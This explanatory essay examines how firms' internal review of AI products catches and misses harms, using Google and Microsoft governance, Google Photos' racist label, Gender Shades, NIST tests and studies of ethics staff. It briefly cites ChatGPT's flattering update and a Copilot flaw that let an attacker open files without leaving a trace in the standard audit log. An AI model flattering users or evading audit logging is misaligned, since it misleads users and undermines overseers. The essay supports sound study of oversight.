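# How technology firms' internal review catches, and misses, harms in deployed AI products

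## How a technology firm reviews an AI product

Internal review is all the work a technology firm does itself to find and stop harms from its products, before and after launch. For an AI product, this usually means some paperwork, a lot of testing, a decision about release, and monitoring once people use the product. Large firms have done this in an organised way since the late 2010s. Google published its AI Principles, a short list of commitments about what it would and would not build, in 2018. Microsoft issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its product teams, in 2019. Firms have largely designed their own reviews, so the details vary between firms and change often.

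To illustrate the stages, suppose a firm runs a popular photo app where users upload 50 million photos a day. It wants to add software that automatically labels each picture with words such as "beach", "dog" or "graduation", so that people can search their albums.

### Before launch

The review starts with an impact assessment, in which the product team writes down what the system is for, what data it uses, who could be harmed and how. *Responsible AI*, an undated guide from Microsoft's IT organisation, describes the mandatory internal tool the firm uses for this. Engineers register a new system during the design phase, giving a description, their division and the name of the colleague who should review it. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the system outside the firm, trigger extra requirements.

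The assessment is only as good as the imagination of the people who fill it in. Five kinds of harm come up again and again:

- Unequal decisions, where a system helps to decide who gets what and treats similar people differently. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, cite COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, in which the news organisation ProPublica found bias against defendants of colour.
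- Worse service for some groups. Frey (2020), in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, writing as a director at Google Cloud, gives an example from outside AI: until 2011 carmakers did not have to use crash-test dummies with female bodies, and women were 47% more likely than men to suffer serious injury in a crash.
- Demeaning portrayal. The photo feature tags a picture of a person with the name of an animal.
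- Dangerous advice. A user asks a health chatbot about calf pain and leaves out a recent long-haul flight, and the chatbot, which does not ask, misses the possibility of a blood clot.
- Misuse by users, such as a fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money.

The obvious risks with a photo labeller are that it will work worse for some people and that it will label people in demeaning ways. A team that thinks of its product as a tool for finding photos of beaches and dogs may not list either risk.

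Specialists then read the assessment. At Microsoft the first reader is a "champion", an employee in the same part of the firm with extra training in the subject. A more thorough release assessment follows, for which the team must document the volume and kinds of data, the possible harms and the planned remedies. Experts from the central Office of Responsible AI, from security and from privacy join the review when the product includes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) or counts as a sensitive use, a category with its own review. A plain photo labeller might be neither, so its review would depend largely on the champion.

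Specialist review rarely ends in a simple yes or no. Frey lists the usual results at Google Cloud: the firm narrows the product to one use, adds guidance or contract terms, or drops it. In one of her examples, which is close to the imaginary feature, Google removed gender labels from its Cloud Vision API, a service that labels images for business customers. The photo team could similarly launch with no labels for people. The feature would lose some useful searches, but this would remove most of the risk of an insulting label.

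The team then runs an offline evaluation, which tests the system on a fixed set of inputs before real users see it. The team runs the labeller on, say, 10,000 photos for which people have already written down the right answers, and counts the errors. Someone has to choose the threshold, the level of evidence at which a rule requires action, and decide whether the test is launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release. The results of other tests are only recorded. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the group behind Ask Microsoft, a chatbot for the firm's customers, uses launch-blocking tests and halts deployment if the answers fall short of set standards for safety and for grounding in source material.

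An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 9,000 of the test photos show people from one group and 1,000 show people from another, and the labeller gets 1% of the first set wrong and 11% of the second. That makes 90 errors plus 110, or 200 in 10,000, an average of 2%. The product passes if the threshold is 3%, although it fails the second group eleven times as often as the first. Subgroup testing, which measures errors separately for each group, reveals the gap. The team must decide beforehand which groups matter and have enough photos of each.

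In red teaming, testers try to make the system behave harmfully so they can find faults that the test set doesn't cover. For the photo app, they might upload pictures taken in bad light, pictures of children in costume or pictures of a funeral. Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), and Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations that year.

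Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in autumn 2025, shows how the tests feed into design. Engineers first attacked the model without filters, and it produced some harmful pictures. They switched on filters for prompts and images, attacked it again, added detectors for the harmful pictures that still got through, and repeated the exercise on a public benchmark. A last review, which looked only at child safety, found that a prompt that doesn't mention children, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", can produce pictures of them. The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would block more harmless images in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

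For the successor model, staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and found a very small number that were possibly harmful, none of them clearly so. This is only partly reassuring. Even if a random sample of 2,000 contains no clear faults, the true rate could be as high as about one in 670 (the standard 95% bound, three divided by the sample size), and a popular generator makes millions of images.

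The firm uses the assessment, the specialists' conditions, the test scores and the list of open faults to decide whether to launch the product, launch it with conditions, delay it or cancel it. The person who decides varies, but is often a senior product manager who is also responsible for the launch date. OpenAI combines offline evaluations with trials on real users before it updates ChatGPT.

### After launch

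Suppose the labeller attaches a grossly insulting label to one photo in 100,000. The offline evaluation, with its 10,000 photos, had only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a photo. At full scale, the same error would occur 500 times a day. Firms release in stages because they cannot afford enough testing before launch to close that gap.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the feature first. At 1% of users, the insulting label appears about five times a day, and the firm can still withdraw the feature easily. Microsoft did something similar with Copilot Cowork, an assistant that sends emails and books meetings for users. An early-access group got it in late March 2026 and everyone else in June. Many firms also run A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The Ask Microsoft team uses these tests and can pause or reverse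 a change. But an A/B test only shows effects on what the product team chooses to measure. If the team measures how often people search their albums, five insulted users a day will not noticeably change the result.

Monitoring is meant to catch problems that don't show up in the figures. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, reads its logs, and follows user feedback and social media. Even so, outsiders often find problems first. Microsoft reports that researchers found an attacker could use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could review more than 90 million entries. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed the log.

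User reports are the cheapest source of warnings, but they also have the highest share of minor complaints. Most people who press "wrong label" in a photo app are reporting a harmless mistake, such as a cat labeled as a dog, and reports of racist labels arrive in the same queue. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws in Microsoft's products, received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 of them, roughly one in eighteen, became full AI safety or security cases. The center also classified 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability". Its reports come mostly from security researchers. A user who finds an insulting label on a family photo would probably complain instead to a support agent who follows a script.

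Someone has to escalate the complaint, which means passing it to a person with the authority to stop, change or report the product. In the photo firm it might go from the support agent to a safety specialist, then to the product manager, then to a vice-president, and anyone along the way can dismiss it as a one-off. Written rules for escalation help. Microsoft, for example, has drawn up incident playbooks on 13 topics and rehearses them in drills.

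The person at the end of that chain can block the offending word within the hour, retrain the model over some weeks, or order a rollback, which replaces the released version with an earlier one. Blocking the word doesn't correct the model's underlying error. Afterwards, a careful firm writes a post-mortem, an account of what failed and what it will change, and adds the photos that caused the failure to the offline evaluation. Some firms also have internal audit, a unit that checks whether the controls work and reports to the board instead of the product team.

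### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft have published more than most firms about who holds these powers. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and Microsoft's report both describe organizing the work along the lines of a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, with the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The two firms' structures are otherwise quite different, and Google has reorganized its own far more.

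*The AI Principles Review Process*, a single undated page from Google, summarises the firm's earlier system. Any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also picked cases from the pipeline of new research and products. They weighed the scale of the likely benefits and harms, applied precedents from earlier decisions (on facial recognition, for instance), and consulted experts on privacy, security and fairness. They could recommend tests or changes before deciding whether Google should pursue the project, and their decision could become a precedent. When a project might affect several products, a council of senior executives decided instead. For example, the photo labeller would go to that council if the same model also powered image search.

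Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other firms, ran two further reviews by 2020, one for its products and one for custom deals before anyone signed them. Frey describes committees that mixed engineers with people from philosophy and social science, and junior staff with executives. She had tried to write a checklist for deciding what was acceptable, but concluded that it could not work because the answer depends on how the technology, data, use and setting combine. Precedent is a sensible substitute for a checklist, but it is weakest for harms unlike any the reviewers have seen.

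Google restructured Responsible Innovation, the team that ran the AI Principles reviews, in early 2024. The team had been a small group in the compliance office, within Google's global affairs division, according to a 2024 *Wired* report excerpted by the news site OODA Loop. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety. A Google spokesperson told *Wired* that the work would continue in a stronger form. In April 2024 Google also moved the Responsible AI teams in its research arm to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that the move would put them closer to where the models are built.

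By February 2026, Google was describing separate reviews for AI models and the applications that use them. A Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves the release of models. Applications, which would include a photo labeller, go through central expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of product. An AGI Futures Council sits above these bodies and is made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises on long-term questions and does not rule on launches.

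In August 2026, news came that Google would move its reviewers again, shifting an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear of losing access. The worry about access seems better founded than the one about independence, since Google itself argued in 2024 that closeness to the builders was an advantage. The effect on independence is harder to judge, because the team would go from depending on the people whose models it reviews to depending on people whose job is to protect Google's standing with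 governments.

Microsoft's oversight structure has hardly changed. The top body is the Responsible AI Council, led by the firm's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from across the business, and it holds quarterly oversight meetings. Below them, division leads put policy into practice, and champions in the product groups do the daily work. The Office of Responsible AI writes the rules, and the people who run the programme report regularly to a committee of the board.

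Microsoft rewrote its rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, over the year to mid-2026, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. The standard now has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular cases, such as software agents that act on their own. For the first time, it also covers other firms' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. To register a generative AI product, employees now answer a small set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit the product's level of risk.

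The questions determine how much scrutiny a product gets, but people still give the verdict, so this is not quite the checklist Frey gave up on. A wrong or unimaginative answer at the start can still put a product on the light route, and Microsoft has added quality checks on the routing, presumably for this reason. Microsoft wants automation because of the volume of reviews. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went to review between July 2025 and June 2026, about ten every working day. Outsiders can't tell from this figure how often a reviewer changed or stopped a launch.

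### What review boards can and cannot do

One useful interview study provides evidence that does not come from the firms' own publicity. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, out of 35 they approached, between July and September 2023. They sought practitioners rather than executives, in companies, government, universities and nonprofits, and promised them anonymity.

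Eight of the 17 had something like an algorithm review board, a committee that examines algorithms before or during use. Four of the boards were in health, two in finance, one in government and one in a technology organisation. Members included privacy officers, clinicians, statisticians and risk managers. The members of five boards were volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely work from people who had other main jobs. A finance firm could approve a low-risk model almost immediately and a complex one in two to four weeks, while one health organisation needed more than a year to approve tools that work with patients' electronic records.

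Five boards could stop a project, but the technology board had no decision power and only reviewed documentation when a release came up. This is a single case and may not be typical of large technology firms, but it shows that a board can review a product without having the power to stop it.

Money was the most common difficulty, mentioned by 13 of the 17. Seven said that people in their organisation saw this kind of governance as a loss because it slowed development. Nearly everyone with a board struggled to define success. Some counted reviews or approvals, two wanted to start counting the mistakes that review had caught, and one of the finance boards measured success by the absence of public failures. One interviewee said that staff doing this work were often among the first to lose their jobs, since a harm that never happened does not show up in anyone's performance figures.

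Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their interviews support only the weaker claim that practitioners like boards. The sample is small, some participants were recruited through a fairness conference and other participants' contacts, and no one measured whether organisations with boards cause less harm.

### Five questions for a public case

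When a deployed product, one that people outside the development team already use, does harm, the stages above suggest what to ask:

1. Was the harm imagined? Did anyone at the firm say or write beforehand that it could happen?
2. Was it tested for, and could the test have blocked the launch?
3. Did anyone notice it, in testing or in use?
4. Did the warning reach someone with the power to act?
5. Did that person act?

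Suppose two firms' photo apps insult users in the same way. At one firm, nobody had thought of this possibility. At the other, a red-teamer had reported the fault three weeks earlier, but a manager launched the app anyway. The news coverage might be identical, but the first firm needs broader testing and the second needs someone who can overrule the manager. Users also regularly notice harms that no one had imagined beforehand.

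Public cases are a skewed sample of what internal review catches and misses. They can overrepresent failures, because users, journalists and courts expose those, while a harm caught in review usually leaves behind an internal document and a short launch delay. Verma and colleagues note that firms rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. Public cases can also overrepresent successes, because firms choose which ones to publish and some failures are invisible to the people they harm. For example, a person whom an algorithm ranks too low seldom learns how it ranked anyone else.

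Public cases can't show how often a firm's internal review succeeds, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose one firm's review catches 95 of 100 serious faults. Four of the five misses make the news, and the firm publishes one of its catches. Another firm's review catches only 50 of 100, but most of the misses cause harm that is hard to notice, so only four make the news. It also publishes one catch. Both firms then have the same public record of four failures and one success. Collecting more public cases would not help, because they would be selected in the same way. To estimate the success rate, an outsider would need the firm's full log of reviews, including the routine ones, and an independent way to find unreported harms.

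## Does technical expertise find bias? Face recognition errors and studies of practitioners

Google Photos is a real example of the imaginary labeller. Google released the app, which stores pictures and sorts them by what they show, in May 2015. In June a friend sent Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, a link to some snapshots on the service, and he noticed a folder named "gorillas". It held more than 80 photos that Alciné, who is Black, had taken of a Black friend at a concert, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*.

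Google had plenty of skilled image-recognition engineers. Why did they miss something that a user saw at a glance, and would more skill of the same kind have helped?

### The missing gorillas

Alciné complained on Twitter, and Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, soon contacted him. Zunger called the error "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015). He promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces and more care over the words the app applied to people. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported his technical explanation, that obscured faces can confuse image recognition and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He also said the software had earlier mislabelled people of all races.

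Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

Someone at Google had apparently thought of this kind of harm, if Zunger's list existed before the complaint, but the testing was too limited to find it. The user who noticed the problem bypassed the support queue and reached a senior engineer through Twitter, who acted on it quickly. A user with no public account and no technical vocabulary might have waited much longer.

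Google's first remedy was to stop the app from using the word "gorilla" at all. Suppose that the app's model scores each picture for every word in its vocabulary, and the app shows the words that score above 0.5. A photo of a Black woman at a concert scores 0.7 for "gorilla", 0.6 for "concert" and 0.3 for "person", so the app shows the first two words. Once the firm blocks "gorilla", the app shows only "concert", but the scores don't change. The model still fails to recognise a person in the picture, so the photo won't appear when the user searches for people. Because users no longer see the offensive label, hardly anyone will complain, and the firm loses its easiest way to learn that the model is still wrong.

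The block also hides photos of real gorillas, so journalists could test for it. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It still found baboons and orangutans. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the firm blocked the four words.

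In 2023 The New York Times ran a smaller test, with 44 images, on the photo apps of four firms. Google Photos now failed to find baboons and orangutans as well, so the block seems to have grown. Apple's app also failed to find most primates. Microsoft's found no animals of any kind, and Amazon's returned a mixture of primates in a search for gorillas. Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web with a picture, matched a photo of a gorilla to other photos of gorillas but did not name the animal. That suggests the technology could recognize gorillas but Google didn't trust it to label them. In September 2024 Google changed the search in Photos to accept longer descriptions (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*), so the 2023 results may no longer hold.

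The block was a sensible first response. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported it "at least for a while", because people seldom need to find a gorilla and the insult does serious harm. Google's spokesman gave much the same reason in 2023. At Google's scale even a very rare error will reach someone, so the firm may never consider it safe to restore the word. But outsiders can't tell whether a firm that keeps such a block has fixed its model and is being careful, or has not fixed it.

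A block in one product also does not prevent similar errors in later ones. Some years later, Google's Nest home-security camera, which tells familiar visitors from strangers, mistook some Black people for animals. This time Google's internal testing found the fault, and the firm rushed out a fix before the product reached customers, according to a person who worked there at the time. If this single anonymous account is right, Google's testing had improved even though a similar error recurred.

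### Gender Shades

The Photos case was an anecdote about one user's pictures. Three years later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured a related fault in several firms' gender classifiers, programs that label a picture of a face "male" or "female". Classifying gender is a simpler task than face recognition, which tries to identify the person.

They began by examining existing test sets. In IJB-A, a US government set designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. So they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as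 darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision company. The products had these error rates:

| Firm | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

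A program that guessed at random would get half the faces wrong, so an error rate of a third is very poor. Testing by sex alone or skin type alone would have shown much less of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

These figures also show how an unbalanced test set can hide the fault. Take Microsoft's error rates for the four groups and suppose they stayed the same on 1,000 people with the make-up of IJB-A:

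- 44 darker women, with 20.8% wrong: about 9 errors
- 160 darker men, with 6.0% wrong: about 10 errors
- 202 lighter women, with 1.7% wrong: about 3 errors
- 594 lighter men, with none wrong: 0 errors

That makes 22 errors in 1,000, or an accuracy of 97.8%. The same program scores 93.7% on the parliamentarians, and in both cases it misclassifies one in five darker-skinned women. An engineer who saw only the 97.8% would have little reason to look further. The test includes only 44 darker-skinned women, so an engineer who did look further would have just nine errors among them to study.

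Poor image quality can't explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the South African portraits, which were of comparable resolution and included both lighter and darker faces. On these, Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter women but got 23.8% of the darker women wrong. The researchers suspected that the firms' training data had too few faces like these, but they couldn't confirm this because the firms had not described their data.

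IBM's product also gave a confidence score with each answer. The scores were close to 1 for lighter faces and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women. IBM could have found this pattern by sorting the scores by skin type, but nobody outside the firms knows whether anyone there had tried.

### After the firms were named

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the versions that the three firms were selling in 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. The original three firms had cut their overall error by between 5.72 and 8.3 percentage points. Microsoft had started at 6.3%, so even the smallest cut would have left it under 1%. Amazon's overall error was 8.66% and Kairos's was 6.60%, but their error rates for darker women were 31.37% and 22.50%.

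The named firms had therefore repaired most of the fault in about a year, so their engineers were able to fix it. In 2017 they had lacked either the knowledge that it existed or a reason to treat it as urgent. The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that urgency mattered, because any firm could have downloaded Buolamwini and Gebru's test set and used it. But the comparison covers only five firms, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving from a worse start.

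Verma and colleagues credit the original audit with leading to fairer AI systems. It did so for the task it tested, but the benefit may not have spread far to other tasks. *Saving Face* (2020), a later paper on the ethics of such audits, reports that the gaps between groups in Amazon's and Microsoft's products were smallest in gender classification, the one task for which both firms had faced a public audit. Firms may be learning to do well on the published test without reducing bias as much elsewhere.

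All these figures describe products from 2017 and 2018, so they are weak evidence about what any of these firms sells today.

### Government tests of face recognition

The best public evidence on face recognition proper comes from NIST, which tests algorithms that developers submit. In one-to-one matching, an algorithm compares two photos to check whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it searches a whole gallery for a face, as when police look for a suspect. In both tasks, a false positive is a match between photos of two different people. To measure the false positive rate for searches, NIST looks up people who are not in the gallery and counts how often the algorithm still returns a candidate at or above the threshold. If this happens in 30 of 10,000 searches, the rate is 0.3%.

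NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in December 2019, covering nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. Most algorithms performed differently for different groups. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives, which can lead to false accusations. But NIST (2019) also found that some algorithms did not have this fault, and that the most equitable were among the most accurate.

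Some developers had largely avoided the gap while others, working on the same problem, had not. This means the gap is not an unavoidable result of making a system accurate, so skilled engineers may be able to reduce it rather than only choose which people the system fails.

NIST has continued this work, publishing a report in 2022 on how to summarise such differences. Its results page, *FRTE Demographics*, has a table, last updated in March 2025, that shows how false positives and false negatives vary with age, sex and race for one-to-one algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers a different task, estimating a person's age from a photo. It reports that both the average error and the gaps between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. Differences between groups are now much easier to look up than they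 were in 2015, so a firm that buys or builds such a system has less excuse for not knowing about them.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested whether biased products come mainly from the people who build them or from the data those people are given, which cases like these can't show. The researchers asked each of about 400 machine learning engineers to write a program that predicts how well people do in maths from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer applied their program to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew from an international test of adult skills.

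The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The first got training data with a realistic sample selection problem, meaning that the people in the data differed systematically from the population as a whole. An employer has this problem if it knows only how well the people it hired turned out.
- The second got data without the problem.
- The third got the flawed data plus a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
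- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for sample selection.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good predictions. To check for discrimination, they fed the programs pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for their sex.

The data mattered most. Engineers with better data produced less biased predictions, and about a third of the benefit came from these engineers working longer and responding more to rewards, which the researchers had not built into the data. This makes sense if an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good. It also means that bad data does harm partly by discouraging the people who have to use it.

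The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias, roughly as in the following example. Suppose that women in the test actually average 250 points, while a program's predictions for them average 240 and scatter widely around that figure. If the engineer reduces the scatter, the typical prediction gets closer to the truth, but the program still rates women ten points too low on average.

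The technical paper had mixed results. Engineers who understood its advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A firm that relies on sending its teams a guide to fairness could easily get similar results.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But they found that engineers of the same sex, men in particular, tended to make similar errors. Averaging two programs removes more error when their errors differ. If the errors of two programs have the same variance *v* and a correlation *r*, the error of their average has a variance of *v*(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore cuts the variance by 10% if the correlation is 0.8 and by 40% if it is 0.2 (both values are invented for illustration).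 So averaging programs by a man and a woman can give a more accurate result than averaging programs by two men, even if neither member of the mixed pair is less biased than the two men.

This result doesn't show that the make-up of a team is irrelevant to catching harm. Only about 20 of the engineers, or about 5%, were Black or Latino, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. More importantly, the experiment measured how people write code for a task that someone else has defined. Alciné caught Google's error because he looked at his friend's pictures and knew what the word meant, not because he wrote better code than Google's engineers. The experiment did not test that kind of noticing. It also left out most of what happens in a firm, where an engineer can ask for new data, argue with a manager or try the product on relatives.

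### Experience, data and power

Experts might miss a harm because they lack the experience to think of it, the data to measure it, or the power to act on it. Two studies of people who work on AI products help separate these explanations. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 members of product teams at ten large companies and surveyed a wider group of 267 practitioners. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, mainly at large technology firms.

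Neither sample is representative. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for unfairness, so they probably spoke to people who cared more about fairness than average. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Both studies also predate much of the review process that large firms now describe for generative AI.

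There is strong evidence that teams miss problems because they lack relevant experience. Several teams in the first study held meetings to think of what could go wrong, but these have the same weakness as an impact assessment. One developer's image captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries. He couldn't easily add the missing photos, because nobody on the team knew what, for example, a Taiwanese star looked like. Another interviewee pointed out that teams start with sex and ethnicity, but the important division for essay-grading software might be between native and non-native speakers. One engineer said "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online", and about half of the survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

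User studies are too small to fill the gap. A chatbot researcher told Holstein and colleagues that her team tested with eight or ten people at a time. If a group makes up a tenth of users, a random sample of ten people has about a 35% chance of including no one from that group. Even if the sample includes someone, that person still has to run into the fault during the session and mention it.

Missing data is harder to separate from missing experience, since a team that never thinks of a group won't collect data about it. But in some cases people clearly know what to look for and can't measure it. US schools, for example, usually bar companies that make teaching software from collecting data on pupils' ethnicity. One hiring-software team tried to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use the results. An engineer working on essay scoring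 needed highly marked essays by African American students, but the data collectors seldom supplied any. Among practitioners whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, by far the most common remedy, which fits the result of the experiment.

Good test data can also help a team find bias. One team credited a carefully built test set with revealing that its captioning software often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to an imbalance in the training data. But collecting data can cause harm. When Google set out in 2019 to add more dark-skinned faces to the data for a phone feature, its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans. Google executives called this "very disturbing", according to The New York Times.

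Ali and colleagues focus mainly on the third explanation, lack of power. Their interviewees mostly found engineers friendly and willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and their bosses judged them on launches. Teams often asked for an ethics review when the model was already trained and the deadline was close. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back her team if it got in the way of a launch.

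Ethics staff also struggled to make their case in the terms the firm used for decisions. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that the firm would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw anyone manage this. Engineers who learned about fairness tests asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed threshold, and without one a test can't block a launch. Some staff got further by offering to help make "a better product" without mentioning ethics.

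Reorganisations made this worse, because people without formal authority depend on knowing whom to ask. The same intern had three bosses in three months. For the same reason, Google's repeated moves of its responsible AI staff since 2024 may have disrupted their work more than an organisation chart would suggest.

Speaking up was also risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one who had to warn of problems just before a launch, with no protection. A director at another large company told the researchers that he had never needed the fairness team because fairness problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

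The five questions from the previous section can roughly distinguish the explanations. If nobody had thought of the harm, the firm lacked experience. If somebody suspected it but couldn't test for it, the firm lacked data. If somebody had found it and the product went out anyway, that person lacked power. Photos looks like a mixture of the first two, going by the former employees' account. OpenAI released ChatGPT's flattering update although some of its expert testers had misgivings, so that case belongs with the third. *Gender Shades* can't be placed with confidence because the firms never published what they had tested beforehand.

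The explanations are also linked. New data costs money, and a fairness team often has to ask the product team to pay for it, so a test set may be missing because the fairness team lacks power. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 36% of respondents said their team gave fairness no priority at all, and only 21% said their team gave it a lot or a great deal. Teams in the first group are unlikely to get a budget for a test set of parliamentarians' photographs. I therefore would not expect hiring more diverse testers to help much by itself in a firm that ignores their reports, although it is probably the cheapest remedy in a firm that acts on them.

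In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali proposes that firms require an ethics review at the start of a project and give reviewers formal authority to insist on fixes before release. Some firms already did something like this for sensitive uses such as bail and sentencing. She also warns that product teams can reduce a required review to ticking off steps they were willing to take anyway. Her interviews can't show how often that happens, or whether products that went through such a review did less harm.

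### What experts are still needed for

Technical skill still matters. Alciné could see that the label was wrong, but he couldn't know how many other people had the same problem, what caused it or whether Google's repair worked. Answering those questions takes a test set, a correct analysis and access to the model. Buolamwini and Gebru are computer scientists, and their audit also gave developers a method for finding and reducing the errors, as Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, pointed out in a commentary on the follow-up study. In the experiment, the engineers who understood the technical advice were the ones who used it to reduce bias.

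Some harms would never be found without experts, however varied the users or the staff. A woman may notice that a program has misclassified her face and object, but a job applicant usually can't tell that a program has ranked them too low. Detecting that error requires comparing thousands of applicants' scores with their actual abilities. Even then, measurement can miss bias, as it did when Twitter tested its image-cropping software for racial bias before launch and found none.

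## Twitter's image cropping: a bias test that passed before launch

Twitter, the social network now called X, used to crop photos automatically so that they took up less room in users' feeds. Users had to click on a photo to see all of it. The software originally centred the preview on the most prominent face it detected. In January 2018, Twitter announced that it was replacing this method with software that predicted where people would look, because the face detector often missed faces and sometimes found them where there were none.

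### How the software chose a crop

Researchers use eye trackers to record where a viewer's eyes rest on a picture. People tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. Twitter used such recordings to train a model that estimates the saliency of each part of a picture, meaning how likely a viewer is to look there.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a later paper by three Twitter employees, describes the steps. The software laid a grid of points over the picture and gave each point a saliency score. If the left and right halves had almost the same scores, it cropped to the centre. Otherwise it trimmed the height or width to keep the highest-scoring point in view. It repeated this for each preview shape.

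The crop depended only on the highest-scoring point in the picture. Suppose a tall picture has one person at each end, and their faces score 0.81 and 0.80. Because of that tiny difference, the preview shows the first person and leaves out the second every time anyone posts the picture. If the picture spreads widely, everyone sees the same person missing. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the input that gives the highest value.

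### The test before launch

Twitter did imagine that the software might favour some groups. Zehan Wang, one of the engineers behind it, said the firm had studied this in 2017 and found no significant bias, according to Lighthouse3's *All Tech is Trash* (2020). Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains the method. The testers compared white people with Black, Indian and Asian people, and men with women. In each trial they:

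1. joined two faces, one from each group, into a single image, in random order;
2. ran the saliency model over the combined image;
3. found the highest score and recorded which person it fell on.

They ran 200 trials for each pair of groups and counted how often the model selected each group. The random order matters because a model biased toward the left side of a picture could otherwise appear biased toward a group.

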